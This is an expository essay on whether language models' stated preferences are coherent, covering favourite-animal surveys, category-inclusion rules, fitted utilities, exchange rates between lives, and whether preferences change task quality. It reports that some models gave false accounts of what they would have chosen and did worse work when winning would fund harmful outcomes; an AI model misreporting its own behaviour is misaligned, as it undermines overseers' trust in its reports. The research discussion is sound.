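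The result shows that a model's favourite can depend on which question comes first, so a tester who asks about several categories in one chat should vary their order. But the result doesn't violate contraction consistency, because neither question narrows the category. A model could fail Schwitzgebel's test and still answer "octopus" to every question about animals, sea creatures and molluscs.

### What models say they would have chosen

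In ten of the chats, the octopus was the model's second favourite. Schwitzgebel asked in each of them whether the model would have chosen the octopus if he had started by asking for its favourite. All ten answers were "no" or "probably not". He also asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. ChatGPT and Grok gave figures at or near zero, Claude's ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, and Gemini's were 0 and 30 per cent. In fresh chats, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude named the octopus 100 per cent of the time, and Gemini named it 70 per cent of the time.

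ChatGPT and Grok both tended to choose mint chocolate chip when asked for their favourite ice cream flavour. They also tended to choose it when asked for their second favourite first, and then wrongly denied that they would have named it as their favourite.

These denials fit other evidence that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which models did this no better than a baseline until they had extra training. To find out which mollusc a model would choose, a tester therefore has to ask for its favourite mollusc in a new chat instead of asking it to predict its choice.

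The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the speaker in a chat is best seen as the thread, meaning that particular conversation. This offers one defence of the models, since a chat that starts with second favourites may create a speaker who really does like crows best and is right to say so. Schwitzgebel replies that this doesn't make the denials accurate. If the speaker comes into existence only with the first question, it should have said that a different first question would have produced a different speaker, one who likes octopuses best. If the speaker already existed, it would have answered "octopus" to that question, so the denial is false.

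His reply works for the denials, but the changing favourites might still be excusable on the thread view, since two speakers can like different animals. The mathematician John Baez reported a chat in which Claude Opus 4.5 came close to saying this. It ranked crows first and octopuses second, then said it had constructed the ranking during the conversation rather than retrieved a stable preference.

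### Why the octopus?

Every explanation the models gave Schwitzgebel mentioned the octopus's intelligence. Dolphins, dogs and crows also have a reputation for intelligence. In Barsalou's terms, intelligence could be an ideal that makes the octopus an excellent favourite even though the octopus is an atypical animal.

Intelligence can't be the whole explanation, however, because the models hardly ever chose great apes, which are also famously clever. Orangutans got 0.3 per cent of the answers in Harrington's survey. The models seem to prefer animals that are both clever and a little surprising. Such animals have received plenty of attention in writing about animal minds. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, research in the 1970s and 1980s made the crow family known for its intelligence, and octopuses were perhaps the field's "celebrities" in the 2010s.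 The octopus may therefore be a typical example of a fascinating animal, though not of an animal in general.

Harrington proposes that the favourites reflect the character that post-training gives an assistant. Developers train models to be friendly and helpful, and a friendly character might like friendly animals, which would explain why dogs beat cats by a median factor of 40 across his questions. When he asked models what traits octopuses and dolphins have, the answers were intelligent, curious, playful and creative, which is roughly how developers want assistants to behave.

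The evidence about dogs is mixed. When asked about favourites, seven models chose cats more often than dogs and five did the reverse, although for three of the seven the margin was a single answer. The words "best" and "likeable" may also favour dogs because people often use such words about them.

A reader of Harrington's post found better support for the character explanation by testing Kimi K2, a Chinese model. The reader wrote the question as a line of dialogue and left the model to complete the reply. The model chose a cat in 17 of 20 runs when the person replying was called Kimi, and a dog in 18 of 20 when the person was called Brad. Harrington got the octopus from the public version of Kimi. The trials were small and informal, but the favourite apparently depended on whose reply the model was writing.

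Human tastes don't obviously explain the octopus's lead. YouGov's *Britons talk about their favourite animals in their own words* reports that 51 per cent of Britons like or love octopuses and only 7 per cent have a negative opinion. But liking an animal is a much weaker preference than ranking it first, and Harrington notes that octopuses almost never appear in lists of people's favourites.

The explanations make different predictions about narrower categories. If models look for clever and surprising animals, they should choose a crow or a parrot among birds and an octopus among molluscs. If a narrow question instead makes models think of typical members, they should choose a robin and a snail.

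### From animals to molluscs

If regularity holds, the survey results set minimum shares for narrower categories. For Harrington's 22 models taken together, the octopus should get at least 37 per cent of the answers when the question is about favourite molluscs or favourite sea creatures. The dolphin should get at least 24 per cent for sea creatures and for mammals. For Schwitzgebel's four models, the octopus should get at least 92.5 per cent for both molluscs and sea creatures.

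No published study seems to have checked these predictions by asking the same models for their favourites in wide and narrow categories. The one-word census includes both animals and sea creatures, but Parikh asked models to name a member of each category, not to choose a favourite.

Molluscs would make a harder test than sea creatures. A model could name the octopus as its favourite sea creature just because it is a familiar one. "Mollusc" probably makes most people think of a snail or a clam, so the typical answer would differ from the model's usual favourite. Forty chats per question would be enough to detect a large change. If the model named the octopus in 37 chats about animals and 28 about molluscs, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors.

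The test would work even if every chat had a different speaker. Anyone with one consistent ranking whose favourite animal is the octopus must also have it as their favourite mollusc. In a mixed population of such speakers, the octopus's share therefore can't fall when the question narrows from animals to molluscs. It could fall only if some speakers were inconsistent or if the question changed who was speaking. "Mollusc" is a rather technical word, for instance, and might bring out a more expert character who prefers an obscure sea slug. To reduce this risk, a tester could mention molluscs in both prompts and change only the category the model chooses from.

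A fall in the octopus's share could also come from ties. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) describes choosers who make a shortlist and then pick from it at random, using fixed weights. Suppose a model's shortlist for animals contains only the octopus, but its shortlist for molluscs contains the octopus and the cuttlefish, with equal weights. The octopus's share falls from 100 per cent to 50, which violates regularity, although the octopus stays on the shortlist, as contraction consistency requires.

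The paper proves that shares satisfy regularity for every choice of weights exactly when the shortlists satisfy both contraction consistency and Sen's property β. Under property β, if two options are both on the shortlist for a narrow set, a wider set's shortlist must include both or neither. The model in the example violates property β by leaving the cuttlefish off its shortlist for animals.

### When the answer is itself a group

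Some of the favourites in Schwitzgebel's chats were crows or ravens, and others were corvids, the whole crow family. He counted them together, which makes sense for his purpose but hides the fact that "corvids" is a wider category. A model that answers "corvids" for its favourite animal and "crow" for its favourite bird is only being more specific the second time, as with "octopus" and "giant Pacific octopus".

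A scoring program can allow for this by counting crows, ravens, jays and magpies as corvids in both questions. Regularity still applies to the combined share, because if no corvid becomes less likely when the question narrows from animals to birds, corvids together can't become less likely either. The combined count is a weaker test, though, because a switch from crows to ravens would not change it.

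If a model names "corvids" as its favourite animal, counting that answer as "crow" would be a mistake, since it might refer to ravens or express a liking for the whole family rather than for one member. A tester can avoid the problem by asking for a species or by giving every model the same list of animals.

### Options that nobody picks

A list has its own effects, because the other items on it can influence a choice. The usual standard for this is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding or removing other options never changes the odds between two that remain. If *p*(*x*, *A*) is the probability of choosing *x* from *A*, then for any *x* and *y* that belong to both *A* and *B*,

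*p*(*x*, *A*) / *p*(*y*, *A*) = *p*(*x*, *B*) / *p*(*y*, *B*).

Under one consistency rule, a model that picks the octopus three times as often as the dolphin among all animals must keep that ratio among sea creatures. This rule is stricter than regularity, which allows the ratio to change as long as neither animal is picked less often when the set narrows.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the stricter rule on 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. The models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and answered with a single letter. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. They scored the change in the odds between the original two as

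2 / (1 + *e*^|*D*|),

where *D* is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means that the odds stayed the same, and a score of 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three.

Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.503 and GPT-4o at 0.301. If every Gemma comparison had scored 0.122, the odds would have changed by a factor of about 15 each time. Yet every model got a perfect score for favouring a portfolio that was better in both respects, and most were nearly perfect at ranking three portfolios without a cycle. Adding a useless third option mostly changed how strongly the models preferred one portfolio to another, and seldom mattered unless the two were close.

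Buchanan and Foster link these failures to position bias, since some models with low scores also favoured the same letter when both portfolios were identical. However, the two scores correlate at only about .24 across the 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the worst possible score for position bias but kept its odds fairly stable, at 0.802.

If a model practically never picks the added option, a change in the odds between the original options also breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one. Suppose a model picks one portfolio 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Adding a third that it never picks changes the split to 75 and 25, so the first portfolio's share rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

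*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports this pattern in simulated traffic, where a language model guides travellers' choice of road. When the researchers added a third road that only 2 per cent of travellers took, the share on the second road rose from 69 to 74 per cent. In another setting, it rose from 55 to 66 per cent when they added a road that 1 per cent took. The travellers adjust their choices over time, so these shares are not independent answers to one question. Even so, a road that hardly anyone uses shouldn't make another road more popular.

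People do this too. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in 1982 that adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one can make the existing one more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) found this and three related effects in several GPT models.

The largest test used Jev, the fast decision model that often failed new versions of the Linda problem. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, called it 299,463 times, mainly to classify customers' messages by what they wanted. They compared the probabilities of the right label and the most plausible wrong label before and after adding a third. Even when the third label was an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, it typically shifted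 the odds enough to turn an even split into about 55 to 45. This shift excludes random variation between runs, which was slightly smaller.

Jev was sorting messages rather than expressing preferences, but one result is relevant to preferences between similar animals, such as crows and ravens. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's average probability fell only from .656 to .640. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would have required a fall to about .49, because the paraphrase would have received as much probability as the original wording. Jev's behaviour is more sensible here than the rule. Someone evenly split between octopuses and crows has no reason to choose octopuses only a third of the time once ravens are added, so regularity is the fairer standard for lists of similar animals.

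Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all the influence of the other labels, but its top answer was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Rating each animal separately would similarly avoid the effects of a list, though the model might judge each animal against a different standard.

GPT-3.5, by contrast, was almost perfectly consistent when it divided budgets between two goods. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their budget choices substantially less consistent. Wen's result and the trials on Kimi are a good reason to keep the model's role the same in questions about wide and narrow categories.

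### Choosing between tasks

Favourite animals have no consequences for a model, so its answers might be unusually easy to sway. Tasks are at least something it could go on to do. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from 12 tasks, such as writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning sabotage or doing nothing. The models only chose a task and did not carry it out. The experimenter gave each task a rating *r* that best reproduced the choices under the formula

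P(*i* beats *j*) = *e*^*r*(*i*) / (*e*^*r*(*i*) + *e*^*r*(*j*)),

with the rating for doing nothing set to zero.

Both models rated the same tasks above zero and the same tasks below zero, whether they answered freely or in JSON. The size of the ratings differed substantially between the two formats. Parikh similarly found that asking for JSON changes one-word answers. Part of the difference arose because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely. The experimenter also suspected that free replies gave the models more room to reason.

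The models then chose between sequences of two tasks. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of its tasks' separate ratings, which the experimenter took as a sign of coherent preferences. But the average of two ratings is always half their sum, so the correlation would be the same if the models averaged the ratings instead of adding them.

Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Neither adding nor averaging the tasks' values explains this, because if each task is better than nothing, the sum and the average should be too. Haiku may have penalized the sequences for the extra work.

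## How language models value groups and their members

The ratings in the experiment on 12 tasks are a small example of fitted utilities, the numbers that best reproduce a model's choices between pairs of options. Researchers have used the same approach to compare how much models value people of different nationalities and animals of different species. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities for 23 models and 500 outcomes, from "You receive a horse" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

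### From choices to utilities

The researchers showed the model pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so each pair yielded a probability instead of a single winner. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, which is too many to test. They started with a random selection, then added pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

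The method assumes that the utility of each outcome varies at random around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Suppose saving an octopus has a mean of 1, saving a snail has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the octopus with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. A program searches for the means and variances that come closest to the observed choices.

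This procedure produces utilities even for a model that answers at random, so the researchers checked how well the utilities predicted the model's choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate lists of animals, religions, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

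A fitted utility mostly reflects how reliably a model picks an outcome, which can differ from how much better the model considers it. Someone may always take $101 over $100 even though the extra dollar hardly matters to them.

### Confidence, cycles and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues ran several tests of whether these preferences were coherent. One was for completeness, which means that for every pair of options, a model either prefers one or ranks them equally. They measured how confidently a model chose and whether it made the same choice when they reworded the question. Larger models chose more confidently and more consistently.

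Transitivity rules out cycles, such as the earlier one among robins, crows and ostriches. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples.

A model could pass both tests and still break the constraints of category inclusion. If it confidently ranked "a bird" above every particular kind of bird, its ranking would be complete and free of cycles. But it would violate betweenness, which requires the value of an unspecified bird to lie between the values of the worst and best birds.

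The third test, which uses lotteries, comes closer. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, so "a bird drawn at random" is a lottery. A chooser has the expected utility property if the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as in Jeffrey's equation. Any chooser with this property also satisfies betweenness. The researchers fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, and compared them with the weighted averages. The gap between the two was smaller in larger models.

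But a lottery like this lists its outcomes and their probabilities. When a model reads "a bird", it has to infer which animals the phrase covers and how common each one is, and typical members could have too much influence on those inferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also used lotteries with unstated probabilities. One outcome was that a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028, and others were victories by individual candidates. Here the wider outcome does include the narrower ones, since each candidate is a Democrat. In larger models, the utility of the wider outcome was roughly the average utility of the individual victories. The gap between the two tended to be smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (correlation of −.68).

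This is the nearest published test of betweenness in a language model, but it isn't a strong one. Candidates from one party may have similar utilities, so a model that considered only the best-known candidate, or reacted only to the word "Democrat", could also come close to the average. The size of the gap from the average also doesn't show whether a model violated betweenness. If the average is 1, a gap of 0.2 violates it when the candidates' utilities run from 0.9 to 1.1, but a gap of 0.5 doesn't when they run from 0 to 2. A model is also unlikely to fail to count a candidate as a Democrat, whereas people often reason about birds as if ostriches weren't included.

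### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities of each good *X*:

U_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln *N* + *b*_X.

On this curve, every doubling of *N* adds the same amount of utility. One unit of *X* is worth as much as *M* units of *Y* when *a*_Y ln *M* + *b*_Y = *b*_X, which gives

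*M* = exp[(*b*_X − *b*_Y) / *a*_Y].

If the curve for *Y* has a slope of 1 and *b*_X is 2.3 higher than *b*_Y, one *X* is worth ten *Y*. If the slope is 0.5, the same difference makes one *X* worth a hundred *Y*. Modest differences in utility can therefore produce very large exchange rates.

In one experiment, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christians' lives. One critic points out that the experiment only recorded which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model said it preferred, and fitted curves to the answers. It did not test whether GPT-4o would advise a government to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, or would weigh charities' results in that proportion.

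The question could also mean "Which of these would be better news?" News that someone has survived an illness may suggest something about healthcare in their country, so a preference between two pieces of news isn't necessarily a judgment about two lives. When another critic rewrote the options so that each stated both who would be saved and who would die, GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one.

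| Exchange rate | Original wording | Explicit trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's lead author replied that the original question was deliberately about states of the world, and that adding deaths to an option describes a different state. The author added that exchange rates also moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. This is a fair defence, but it means that "ten to one" describes GPT-4o's quick answers to one form of question.

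### Changes of wording, order and task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether small changes in how they asked the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task. Five models chose between outcomes either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included saving 100 cats, dogs, bees or elephants. The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of .96, because the best outcomes stayed near the top and the worst near the bottom in every task. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two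 tasks. Outcomes involving animals moved most, by an average of 3.1 places.

Exchange rates varied more. Trhlik and colleagues defined them as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Such ratios can change greatly when the second utility is close to zero, but the variation remained when the researchers measured everything against receiving $1 million or $100 million. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. A tester who asks about birds in an essay and robins in a news article could easily mistake this variation for a violation of betweenness.

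The order of the options also affects the models' choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting choices.

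Averaging over the two orders of the options can also hide how much the answers depend on order. In one informal trial, GPT-4o mini chose $30 over saving a life 68 per cent of the time in one order, but almost always chose the life in the other. The average is a mild preference for the life, which doesn't describe either set of answers. The paper's lead author tried the same prompt and got the life as the answer every time, so the example may not be reliable.

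Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way options were presented had distorted earlier results on models' moral judgments. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what models would pay for features such as a view. The order of the options biased even the larger models' answers, and it biased the smaller models' so strongly that the researchers could not fit their statistical model. An option's position is most likely to decide the answer when two options are almost equally attractive, as "a bird" and "a robin" may well be.

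### One group under two names

Most published exchange rates compare groups at the same level, such as one nationality with another, so they can't show an inconsistency between a group and its members. An exception is an informal replication on newer models, which included immigrants in general as well as legal, skilled and undocumented immigrants.

Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the life of an undocumented immigrant more than three times as much as that of an immigrant with no further description, and four times as much as that of a legal immigrant. Its value for immigrants in general seems to lie between its values for the two subgroups, as betweenness requires.

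However, the list also included "illegal aliens", which refers to largely the same people as "undocumented immigrants". Haiku ranked undocumented immigrants highest of all the groups and illegal aliens second from the bottom. If the subgroup is called "illegal aliens", the rankings violate betweenness, because Haiku placed immigrants in general above both legal immigrants and illegal aliens. The gap between the two names is large, though immigrants in general lead legal immigrants by so little that the difference could be noise.

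This gap fits a reaction to the name better than it fits the other two accounts of how a chooser could value a category. The comparison doesn't isolate that reaction, though, because the two names may also bring different people to mind.

Not every model showed Haiku's differences. GPT-5 valued all the immigrant groups except illegal aliens about equally, and Grok 4 Fast showed little difference between racial groups or between men and women.

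### One human or a hundred dogs

When a model chooses between a human and a dog, it might be responding to the species or to what it assumes about each individual. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models two kinds of dilemma that help separate these explanations.

In the first, two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs. The model can save the passengers of only one boat, or answer that it can't decide. The models nearly always saved one human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. Adults in an earlier study also favoured humans, but less strongly, and children aged five to nine favoured them less still.

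In the second kind, a human and a chimpanzee have the same fatal disease, and there is only enough medicine for one. Each has either high or low cognitive capacity, and both are equally able to suffer. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that saving either was equally right.

| Cognitive capacity | Models' answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both high or both low | All seven had no preference | Human |
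| Human higher | Six favoured the human, one had no preference | Human |
| Chimpanzee higher | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference | Human |

One explanation is that the models' choices depend on cognitive capacity, and that by default they treat a human as having more of it than a dog or pig. The description of the chimpanzee replaces that default. The models also tended to favour the more capable of two humans or two chimpanzees, so descriptions can change their choices even when the species is the same.

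But the two kinds of dilemma differ in the animal as well as the description, since one uses dogs and the other a chimpanzee. No dilemma offered a choice between a human and a chimpanzee without mentioning capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues also warn that the models may have relied on capacity only because the question drew attention to it. They suggest highlighting an irrelevant trait to see whether models start to favour that too. The human questionnaires were also probably in the models' training data, so a model could have recognised the chimpanzee question as a test of prejudice against animals.

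If models fill in missing details, they may treat "a bird" as a typical bird, such as a robin. A model that did this would value an unspecified bird about as much as a robin, and describing the bird should reduce the effect. These results would support the typical-member account, but nobody seems to have tested for them.

Another part of the study suggests that models sometimes group animals by how people use them. Four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They continued without objecting in 59 per cent of cases on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused in 95 per cent when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. A cow is more closely related to a dolphin than to a pig, so these groups don't follow ancestry. If a model values dolphins and cows very differently, a tester therefore can't assume that it was treating them as mammals.

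### Sixty cockroaches

People in the Atlanta survey offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Language models rarely make such an obvious error in pairwise choices. Zhou and Ackerman's list of animal outcomes included different numbers of each species, such as one, two or 60 cockroaches. For all seven models, saving more animals of the same species always had a higher fitted utility.

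This is evidence against the simplest form of averaging. If a model valued a group by its average member, it would value 60 pandas the same as one. The evidence doesn't rule out Kahneman's suggestion that people start from their feeling about a typical member and then adjust slightly for size, because even a tiny adjustment would rank larger groups above smaller ones.

The utilities suggest the adjustment can be small. For Qwen3.6 Plus, one cockroach had a utility of −2.49, two had −2.13 and 60 had −1.94. Going from one to two added 0.36, while adding another 58 added only 0.19. If utility grew logarithmically with the number of cockroaches, the second increase would be almost five times as large as the first. All three outcomes were at the very bottom of the ranking, so the model probably rejected them in most comparisons, which makes their exact utilities uncertain.

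One human had a utility of 2.15 in the same ranking. A logarithmic curve through the values for one and 60 cockroaches would reach that level only at about 10¹⁵ cockroaches. This number depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, so an exchange rate this far outside the quantities tested can mean very little.

Models seem less sensitive to the size of an amount when they see only one at a time. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. The researchers estimated an exponent *ρ* that describes how the rating grows with the amount. If the rating is proportional to the amount raised to the power *ρ*, then *ρ* = 1 means that doubling the money doubles the rating, and *ρ* = 0 means that the amount makes no difference.

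The exponents for nine assistants ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. A 60-fold increase, from £0.20 to £12, would multiply the rating by about 4.5 at the top of this range and by only 1.04 at the bottom. Some flattening is reasonable, since few people would feel 60 times happier about £12 than about £0.20, but a model with an exponent of 0.01 hardly responds to the amount.

The contrast with the animal choices resembles Hsee's finding that people judge amounts better when they can compare options. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because one used money and the other used lives, and they tested mostly different models. Asking the same models both to rate different numbers of birds and to choose between them would show whether the format explains the contrast.

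Neither experiment tests whether a model values a part as much as the whole, as people did with rescue equipment and disaster preparedness. No published study seems to have tested this in language models. Comparing prices for 60 pandas and one panda is not a substitute for such a test, because a set of pandas has no lower-valued members to reduce its average.

### Prices and trade-offs

Models may seem more coherent when they choose between pairs than when they give other kinds of answer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines numerical judgments that models make on behalf of a person whose tastes they have read about. One such judgment is how much a price would have to change to make that person indifferent between two offers.

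These answers must add up if each offer has one fixed dollar value. If the person would pay $20 more for *A* than for *B* and $30 more for *B* than for *C*, they should pay $50 more for *A* than for *C*. An answer of $35 would still rank the offers correctly, so a test for cycles alone would not detect the inconsistency. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent. However, the judgments concern someone else's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about models' own stated preferences.

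*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested models' own preferences in trade-offs designed for AI systems. Coherent preferences were rare. Some models adapted as the stakes changed, some switched at a threshold, and others traded off weakly or not at all. These results are weaker evidence of coherent preferences than those of *Utility Engineering*, but a smooth trade-off is a more demanding standard than a ranking without cycles. For example, someone who refuses to trade a human life for any number of cockroaches shows no trade-off but still has a clear ranking.

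### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities estimated from a model's forced choices predicted its answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Forced choices can therefore predict open answers fairly well, but both are stated preferences and don't show how the model would act.

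Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank higher. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese text into English. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. Each comparison paired an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking with one from the bottom third. Three other models then judged the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each would fund.

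| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred rather than less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort rather than no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome rather than no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so it is compatible with no effect. The second result shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did produce worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the outcomes had some effect on their work.

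A model may have learned to perform equally well whoever benefits, which would be sensible for an assistant and would not make its ranking meaningless. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and note that preferences could still affect behaviour in other settings. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. If a model values "birds" inconsistently with robins and penguins, this is therefore more likely to affect its advice about conservation charities than how well it writes an essay.

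### The missing matched study

No published study seems to have asked the same model to value both a biological group and its members, changing only the category between questions. The examples in Zhou and Ackerman's animal rankings are particular kinds of animal, such as giant pandas, orcas and cockroaches, and include no wider group such as mammals.

The Animal Harm Benchmark assesses whether language models' replies might encourage harm to animals, but its format could also be used to compare the prices models put on birds, robins and penguins. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, the benchmark combines 50 animal categories with 50 question templates to make 2,500 questions, including some about willingness to pay. Every category appears in the same questions, so a difference between two categories can't come from the wording.

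Adding "60 birds are saved" to a list of outcomes would not be enough to show that a model's values are inconsistent. The model might rate this outcome above saving 60 robins, 60 crows or 60 ostriches because it interpreted "birds" as a species it values more, such as parrots. It might also value a mixed group for its variety, even if it values each bird in the group less than a crow.

A cleaner question would describe a sanctuary with only robins, crows and ostriches, and say that one bird drawn at random will be saved. The other outcomes would be saving one robin, one crow or one ostrich from the same sanctuary. Under betweenness, the random bird's utility must lie between the lowest and highest of the other three. The test would work best with animals that the model values very differently, because a small error in the fit could put the random bird's utility outside a narrow range.
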